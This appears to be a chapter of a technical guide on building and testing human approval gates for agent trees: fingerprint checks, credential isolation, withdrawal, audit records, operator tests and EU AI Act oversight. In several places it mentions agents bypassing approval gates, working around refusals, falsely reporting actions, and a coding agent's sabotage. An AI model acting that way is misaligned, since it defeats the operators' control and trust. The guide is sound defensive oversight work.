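An all-or-nothing bundle makes sense if a partial result would be worse than none and the operator can judge every action now. Suppose two company programs have to switch to the new database after the copy. If only one switches, they will work from different records, so the operator should approve both switches or neither. P1, P2 and P3 do not qualify, because P2 has to wait for the copy.

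Under the all-or-nothing rule in TanStack's *Approval Flow Processing Architecture*, the set of answers must contain each pending request ID exactly once, and the server validates every answer and edit before it runs anything. A later action can still fail after an earlier one has succeeded, so a bundle also needs a way to reverse the completed steps.

### The fingerprint check

While a request waits, another agent may change the data, a developer may change the code, or a bug may change the arguments. A reader can't tell from a log entry such as "The operator approved P2" whether the deletion about to run is the one the operator saw. Researchers have also found ways to get around approval prompts, which is another reason to check the action itself just before it runs.

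The harness can do this with a fingerprint, which is a hash of everything the approval depends on. For practical purposes, any change to the text gives a different hash:

fingerprint = hash(action, arguments, origin path, data version)

The data version identifies the state of the data that the decision depends on. It can be a counter that a database increments with every change. The harness has to write the four parts in a fixed format, because otherwise the same arguments in a different order would give a different code.

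```
when the request opens:
    compute the fingerprint and show it with the request

when the operator approves:
    check that the answer carries the fingerprint of the request shown
    store the approval, its fingerprint and its expiry time

just before the action runs:
    block further changes to the data
    compute the fingerprint again
    if it differs, or the approval has expired:
        do not run the action
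        show the operator what changed and ask again
    in one database operation:
        mark the approval as used, unless someone has used
        or withdrawn it
    if that succeeded: run the action
```

Bernstein, a software project that uses approval cards, applies the check to the operator's answer. The answer must repeat the exact hash of the card on the screen, and Bernstein refuses it if the hash matches no card it issued or if the card has expired.

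For P2, the check could go like this:

| Time | What happens | Change counter of the old database |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 14:00 | The copy matches, and the harness shows P2 | 51,200 |
| 14:20 | The operator approves P2 | 51,200 |
| 14:21 | Three new customers sign up, and the website saves them in the old database | 51,203 |
| 14:22 | Cleanup is ready to delete, but the fingerprints differ, so the harness stops it | 51,203 |
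| 14:23 | Backup copies the three new records, and a program compares the databases again | 51,203 |
| 14:25 | The operator gets a new request: "3 records added since you approved. The copy now includes them." | 51,203 |

Without the check, Cleanup would have deleted the only records of three customers. Backup can copy the new records without another request because P1 explicitly covers changes made before P2.

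If new records keep arriving, the operator could get the same request over and over. Suppose one arrives at random every 10 minutes on average, and 20 minutes pass between showing P2 and running it. The chance that no record arrives in that time is e^(−20/10), or about 14%, so the operator would answer about seven requests on average before one deletion went ahead. It is better to send new sign-ups to the new database before P2 opens, and to make the old one read-only.

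Making the old database read-only also prevents another record from arriving in the few milliseconds between the last check and the deletion.

### Choosing what the fingerprint covers

A fingerprint should cover enough to catch real changes, but not so much that it causes needless questions. For P4, it should include the invoice and any refunds already paid on it, but not the whole billing database.

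Some decisions depend on a condition more than on an exact state. Deng and colleagues tested this with banking tools in Agno 3.1.12, another agent framework. A person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Before the transfer ran, another authorized payment reduced the balance. In all four such runs with each of the three models, the transfer went ahead and broke the condition.

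A fingerprint of the arguments alone would not have helped, because the arguments had not changed. Including the balance in the fingerprint would have stopped the transfer, but it would also block a transfer after a harmless deposit. In such a case the harness should store the condition itself, "at least this much must remain", and test it just before the transfer.

In OpenClaw, approval of a shell command covers the exact arguments, the working directory and, where possible, the program file that will run. If the command runs a script and someone changes the script after the approval, OpenClaw refuses to run it. If it can't identify the one script file to check, it doesn't offer the command for approval. OpenClaw describes this check as a best effort, since a script can load other files. The operator still has to know what the script does, because an unchanged script may have been dangerous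 from the start.

For commands on another machine, OpenClaw stores the approved plan and runs it. It discards later changes to the command or directory, but rejects the run if the environment settings have changed. Discarding a change is safe because the approved version runs anyway, but rejecting the run lets someone know about the change.

### Keeping the key away from the agent

An approval check protects nothing if the agent can bypass it. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that when a person merges a code change by hand, they approve and perform the merge with the same login. With an agent, the person may approve on one screen while the agent holds the password needed to carry out the action, so the agent could act without approval.

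In their design, only a small program called a commit adapter holds the password. Before it acts, it checks four things:

1. The run passed through the approval gate that its actual path required.
2. The decision was made under the version of the company's rules that the system fixed at the start.
3. The action is exactly the one in the approval. For an edit, the record holds three hashes: the original, the change and the result.
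4. If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, it checked that this was valid and wrote a new record.

For the database move, Cleanup should therefore not have the password to the old database. It would ask the adapter to delete the database, and the adapter would refuse without a valid approval of P2. Because the design fixes the rules at the start, a ban that the company adds during a long wait may not apply to a pending request. A builder should check the request against the latest "forbid" rules just before the action.

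Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of the design on records of 271,035 past decisions about code changes, translations and writing suggestions. They rebuilt the stored hashes correctly in all 252,386 cases where the data included the finished text or code. Their program also correctly classified 999 made-up plans, rejecting those with a missing gate, the wrong kind of gate or a gate on only some of the paths. They did not run the design in a live system, so its effect on real mistakes is unknown.

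Their most useful result for a builder concerns reusing an old answer when a new case looks the same:

| | Code changes | Translations | Writing suggestions |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Reviews that reuse would have avoided | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Share of those in which the person had decided differently | About 4% | About 32% | About 38% |

The system counted two cases as the same only if a chosen set of facts matched exactly. People still decided differently in about a third of the matching translations and writing suggestions, probably because their decisions depended on something outside that set. These differences are not always errors, but they are a good reason to require separate approval for each risky action, even if it resembles the last one.

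### Two screens and repeated answers

An operator may see the same request on a laptop and a phone. OpenClaw's *Multi-surface operator approvals*, a design with a five-stage rollout, keeps one database record per request and applies the first valid answer from any screen. The database changes the status only if the request is still pending and its deadline has not passed, so two answers that arrive together can't both succeed.

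| What arrives second | What OpenClaw's design does |
| :- | :- |
| The same answer | Reports success and changes nothing |
| A different answer | Keeps the first and shows it to the person |
| Any answer to an expired request | Treats the request as denied |

Canceled requests and those still pending when OpenClaw restarts also count as denied. The restart rule is strict because OpenClaw keeps the details of the waiting command only in memory, so it has nothing safe to resume. The rule suits short waits better than approvals that may take days.

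The design also works for an agent tree, where it shows a sub-agent's request in the sessions of the agents above it, up to 64 sessions in all, without copying the request or waking those agents. Seeing a request there does not give anyone the right to answer it. Holloran adds that if a deputy answers for the operator, the harness should check, when the action runs, that the deputy is allowed to perform it. For example, a support worker who can't issue a $5,000 refund should not be able to approve one.

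An action can run more than once even if the system accepts only one answer, because a program may retry after a lost connection. OpenClaw therefore uses a second database operation to mark a one-time approval as used. TanStack warns that without stored state on the server, its approval process can't guarantee that an action runs exactly once.

If the program crashes after marking the approval as used, the record doesn't show whether the action ran, so the harness has to look at the result. For P2, it can check whether the old database still exists. For P4, it can repeat the payment under the same unique key.

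### Withdrawing an approval

First-answer-wins has a drawback when both answers come from the same person. Suppose the operator approves P2 on a phone, then opens the laptop, notices a problem and presses Refuse. The approval stands, even though the operator now wants to refuse.

A builder can treat a late refusal as withdrawing the earlier approval, as long as the action has not started. A late approval should not cancel a refusal, because a mistaken deletion does more harm than a delay. The withdrawal and the start of the action both have to change the same record, and the database allows only one change to succeed. If the action has already started, the screen should show the operator that it is too late to withdraw approval.

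Telling the agent that an approval has been withdrawn is not enough to cancel it. In another of the Agno tests by Deng and colleagues, a person approved one bank transfer, then sent the agent a message withdrawing that approval and approving a different transfer. In all four such runs with each model, the first transfer ran before the agent processed the message, which had changed the conversation but not the stored approval.

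OpenClaw handles this better for the standing approvals of scheduled jobs. It checks each approval just before the command starts, so a withdrawal takes effect even if the job has already started. In the database move, withdrawing P2 should also keep P3 closed.

### The record to keep

AWS recommends recording who made each decision, why and when. Anthropic (2026) added a short record of this kind to exported session files in October, with each decision, how it came about and the time. To find out later why a database is gone, a company needs more detail:

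| Entry | Example for P2 |
| :- | :- |
| Request | P2, from Lead agent > Data > Cleanup |
| What the operator saw | The full request, and the version of the screen that displayed it |
| Action | The original call, any edit and the final call |
| Fingerprint | The hash, with the change counter at 51,203 |
| Decision | Approved by the operator at 14:31 on the laptop: "Copy checked, contract signed" |
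| Rules | Version 12 of the approval rules |
| Earlier decisions | Approval at 14:20, void because three records arrived |
| Start | 14:32 |
| Result | At 14:33, a program confirmed that the old database no longer existed |

The result needs its own entry because a system can record an approval and never do the work, as in CrewAI. The harness should fill in that entry from the database, not from Cleanup's report, which could be wrong.

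OpenClaw keeps finished records for 30 days and leaves passwords and other secret settings out of them. A company that has deleted its original customer database may get questions about it much later, so it should probably keep the record of P2 for longer.

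## Testing whether the approval system works

An approval system can fail because of its software or its operator, and each needs its own tests. A builder can test the software with scripted agents, so that every result is clearly right or wrong. Testing the operator requires statistics over many decisions, because even a careful person sometimes misses things.

### Testing the machinery with scripted agents

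A scripted agent follows a fixed list of tool calls instead of using a language model, so it requests the same actions on every run and reaches its approval gate exactly when the test requires. Its tools are stand-ins that write a line to a log instead of deleting a database or paying a refund. The builder should judge every test by this log, because an agent can report an action that never ran.

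The tests below use the agent tree from the database move. The last two go beyond delivery and timing to check that agents do not carry out an action the operator has rejected.

| Test | What the script does | Expected result |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Each depth | In three separate runs, the lead agent, Data and Cleanup call a gated tool | One request per run, with the right origin path; the log stays empty until the approval and then shows one action |
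| Same instant | Backup, Billing and Notices wait for a shared signal and call their tools together; in a second run, one agent makes three calls in one step | Three requests with three different IDs |
| Reverse order | The test answers the last request first | Each agent gets the answer to its own request |
| Partial answer | The test approves one of three independent requests | That action runs once, and the other two stay pending under the same IDs |
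| Restart | The test kills the program during the wait, starts it again and approves | The request is still there under the same ID, and no side effect happens twice |
| Duplicate answer | The test sends one approval twice in a row, then from two processes at once | One action; the second answer changes nothing |
| Expired request | The test moves the clock past the deadline and then approves | No action; the agent gets a message that nobody answered, and its parents can continue |
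| Changed data | After approving P2, the test adds a customer to the old database | The fingerprint check stops the deletion, and the operator gets a new request that shows the change |
| Refusal | The test refuses P2 | No deletion; P3 closes, and the lead agent receives the recorded refusal |
| Stop | The test stops the tree while Backup is working and Cleanup is waiting | Every agent stops, and a late approval of P2 has no effect |

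The answers in a test should differ from each other. If the test approves all three requests, two answers can change places and the log will look the same. The reverse-order test could go like this:

```
start three scripted agents: A pays $1, B pays $2, C pays $3
wait until three requests are pending
check that the three request IDs differ
refuse C
approve B
change A's payment to $9 and approve it
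wait until every agent has finished
check the log: A paid $9, B paid $2, C paid nothing
```

The restart test needs a second version, where the program crashes after the refund goes out but before the harness records it. When the harness restarts, it should check whether the refund went through before trying again.

Some faults depend on timing and appear only occasionally. If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, the chance that it appears in none of 300 runs is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A builder who gets 300 clean runs of the same-instant test can therefore be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 1%. The four requests in the database move can arrive in only 24 orders, so a script can test every order rather than a sample, checking each time that P2 opens after the verified copy and P3 after the deletion.

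The builder can check that a test is able to fail by breaking the harness on purpose. For example, if the builder gives all pauses the same ID and the same-instant test still passes, the test is faulty.

Scripted agents also can't show how a model reacts to a refusal. The builder should repeat the refusal test with the real model and look for workarounds, such as Cleanup emptying the tables of a database it isn't allowed to delete.

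### Checking the workflow before it runs

Scripted tests cover only the routes that the scripts take, so they could miss a branch that leads to the deletion after a network error. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks every route without running any agent. It converts a workflow written for an agent framework (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's ADK) into a graph of steps and connections.

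To find a route that avoids approval, the program does three things:

1. It takes a list of sensitive tools, such as `delete_database`.
2. It removes every human step from the graph.
3. It follows the remaining connections from the start. If it can still reach a sensitive tool, some route leads there without a person, and the program prints that route.

If the database move had a normal route to the deletion through the operator's approval of P2 and an error route that went straight to the deletion, removing the approval step would cut the normal route but leave the error route.

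This route-by-route check is optional. The simpler version only confirms that the workflow has at least one human step, so a database move with a gate at P1 but none at P2 would pass. Other checks find steps that lead nowhere and exits that no route reaches. A builder can also write rules about order, such as requiring human review after every email draft. In one workflow, the program found a missing review that ten random simulated runs had not shown.

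Xavier and colleagues tried the program on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, with typical defects included. Five had a structural fault and ten had no human step, although some of the ten arguably did not need one. These counts show what the program can detect, but they don't measure how common the faults are. Checking a graph of 5,000 steps took about a tenth of a second, so a developer can run the check after every code change.

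The program identifies a human step in LangGraph by the word "human" in its name. It would miss an approval step called `confirm_deletion` and raise a false alarm. It could also wrongly count a step called `human_readable_summary` as an approval gate. Agents that join the tree during a run are not in the graph, which is a serious gap when the lead agent decides as it goes which sub-agents to start. The route check also doesn't cover what happens after a refusal, so the builder still needs the scripted refusal test.

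### Testing the operator with wrong requests

The builder can test whether the operator notices mistakes by inserting requests that look real but are wrong. No agent is waiting for the answer, and approving such a request only records a miss.

The operator has to agree to these tests beforehand, and should know roughly how often they will come, who will see the results and how the results will be used. A miss is a reason to change the screen or the workload. Punishing the operator for misses makes refusing anything unusual the safest response, so the test then measures caution instead of attention.

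Someone other than the operator should write the test requests and check that each contains the evidence needed to recognize the mistake. For the database move, they could include:

- a refund of $940.00 on an invoice of $94.00
- a deletion that names the new database instead of the old one
- an email to `all_contacts` under an explanation that mentions only current customers
- two refunds that are each within the limit but exceed it together

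The same number of correct requests should go through the same process, because an operator who refuses everything would catch every mistake.

After the operator answers a test request, the screen should show that it was a test. Otherwise the operator might act on it, for example by telling a colleague that the old database is gone. But this makes the operator more alert for a while. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had failed visibly, and only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they are a good reason to space the tests at random, with many real requests between them.

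The operator's own impression can't replace such tests. Participants in the same study resolved 28 of 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

### How much 40 tests can tell

Suppose the operator refuses 30 of 40 wrong requests. The measured catch rate is 75%, but another 40 tests might give 65% or 80%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a plausible range for the true rate:

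(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of tests, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If *p* is 0.75 and *n* is 40, the interval is about 60% to 86%.

| Wrong requests refused | Measured rate | 95% interval |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 30 of 40 | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| 34 of 40 | 85% | 71% to 93% |
| 300 of 400 | 75% | 71% to 79% |

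To be reasonably sure of a catch rate above 70%, a company needs at least 34 catches out of 40, and it should set that target before the tests begin. The target is demanding, given that the testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer than 14% of dangerous commands.

The average can hide poor performance on one type of error. An operator who catches 18 of 20 wrong amounts (90%) and 12 of 20 wrong targets (60%) also scores 30 of 40. The formula assumes that every test has the same chance of success, which is not true if the operator tires during the day. At one test per working day, 40 tests take eight weeks, and the result applies only to that operator and that screen.

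### Comparing separate and consolidated requests

Merging several requests into one message should help the operator see how they fit together, but the message is longer, and a mistake in one item may be easier to miss. The builder can test the same cases in both formats, as separate prompts and as a merged message. Each case needs two versions with different names and amounts, so that the operator doesn't recognize it the second time. Half the cases should appear in merged form first.

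*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants supervise an assistant through 18 actions in one simulated day. Every group gets the same descriptions of the actions, and the groups differ only in which actions trigger a permission prompt, run automatically or stay blocked.

The comparison needs many cases. If the operator catches 30 of 40 mistakes in merged requests and 24 of 40 in separate ones, merged requests do 15 percentage points better, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points worse to 35 points better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points, the builder would need about 150 wrong requests in each format. A single operator at one test a day would need more than a year, so practice sessions in which several people play the operator make more sense.

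A published experiment on a related question had the same difficulty. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 unpaid volunteers each judged six safe and six unsafe requests from an agent. In one example, the user has allowed an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file that it built from the raw invoices. The file name and the recipient look fine, so the mistake is visible only to someone who connects the request with earlier steps. Each of four groups of 20 used a different screen:

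| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's limits and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the log, with the relevant steps linked to a statement of the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

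Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organizing them seems to have helped further, but the size of that effect is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 points, with an interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. People also took longer with the better screens and approved fewer safe requests. At these median times, 40 requests would take about 11 minutes with the short description and 22 with the linked facts.

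The experiment showed people one request at a time, so it does not show whether merging requests helps. It does suggest adding the operator's original limits to a merged message, along with one sentence on the combined effect that the operator can check. One sentence was not always enough, since people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two screens when the mistake depended on a chain of several steps.

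The volunteers also received correct statements of the effect. In a separate test, the program meant to produce such statements missed 13 of 120 violations, so a real operator would get no warning about them.

### Studies of people supervising several agents

A dashboard can help one person keep more agents busy without making that person better at correcting them. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once, most commonly in three sessions. The developers described failing to notice when agents had stalled or needed an answer, and losing track of what each session was doing.

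The researchers then built a tool that plans tasks with their dependencies, keeps a log for each agent and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers worked through six short coding tasks with the tool and a matched set without it:

| | Usual setup | With ParallelPilot |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Tasks finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |
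| Developers who finished all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

The developers did not report significantly more control or more success in redirecting agents. In an approval system, a similar dashboard could bring requests to the operator sooner without improving the operator's decisions.

Long and colleagues also cite an experiment with more than 100 developers, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. Warnings on approval requests are therefore worth testing, like the rest of the screen.

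*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes real X-ray experiments that one person ran with a team of agents under a lead agent. The lead agent introduced the most errors and caught many of its own. Among errors that the agent or person responsible missed, the human often caught about as many as the lead agent did. The human tended to notice results that made no scientific sense, often from charts that an agent had drawn, while agents found problems in code and logs. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants.

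This supports showing the operator results, such as a sample of customer records in the new database, as well as the commands that produced them. However, it was not a controlled comparison, and the counts leave out errors that nobody noticed.

Evidence from everyday work is still rare. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, so results will probably differ in live use.

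### What to measure in use

Once the system is running, the harness can collect most of the useful measures by itself. Each can look good for a bad reason:

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it can hide |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Lost or misrouted pauses | Match every pause to one outcome and to the agent that received it | Actions that never reached a gate, so no pause exists |
| Requests per hour | Count the requests shown to the operator | A low number may mean good rules or an operator who has switched the prompts off |
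| Waiting time | Measure from the pause to the answer, including time in a batch | A short average can include a few requests that waited all day |
| Decision time | Measure from opening a request to answering it | A quick answer may mean a clear request or an unread one; a slow one may mean a coffee break |
| Refusal rate | Divide refusals by decisions | A low rate may mean good agents or an inattentive operator |
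| Actions later reversed | Count approved actions that someone undid | A low number may mean good decisions, or that nobody checked or nobody could undo the action |

The refusal rate is the easiest measure to misread because it doesn't show whether the operator refused the right requests. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are wrong. One operator refuses exactly those 30, while another refuses 30 at random and catches about one of the wrong ones. Both have a refusal rate of 3%. Only inserting requests known to be wrong, or later checking a sample of approved actions, would show the difference between the two operators.

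Records kept outside the approval system help with the first measure. If the database server's log contains a deletion and the harness has no approval for it, an agent has bypassed the gate. The builder should record the waiting time for the slowest 5% of requests as well as the average.

Decision time is most useful when compared with the same operator's usual pace. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. If an operator's decisions become much faster and the catch rate on inserted requests also falls, the likely cause is fatigue, and the harness should send fewer requests. If the catch rate stays the same, the operator may have learned to read the screen faster.

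### Evidence for Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Some of these tests could also serve a legal purpose. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems for hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The requirement would probably apply to an agent tree that screens job applicants, but not to one that moves a customer database.

The requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and at August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A system on the market before its start date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design does not change.

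The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page calls for oversight that fits the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider has to supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Tests that could serve as evidence |
| :- | :- |
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect problems | Catch rate on inserted wrong requests; delivery of pauses from every depth |
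| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much | The operator's confidence compared with actual results, with the results shared afterward |
| Interpret the output correctly | Questions about what a request would do, before the operator answers it |
| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | Refusal, changed-data and withdrawal tests |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | The stop test, with several agents at work |

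*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of showing compliance. A checklist takes little effort, but it can confirm that a stop button exists or that the operator has had training without showing that oversight works. An experiment can show whether people detect and override wrong outputs, but it takes time and expertise, and its results may not apply in another setting. The paper suggests combining the two, for example by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. For an agent tree, the scripted tests take little enough effort to repeat with every release, and the builder can run the operator tests only when the screen, the model or the person answering changes.

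No test result guarantees compliance with the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a system meets a requirement if it follows an official European standard for that requirement. Only the standard on quality management had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month.

Article 14 also has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. One operator can't meet that rule alone, so the harness would have to hold the action until a second person has also confirmed the match.
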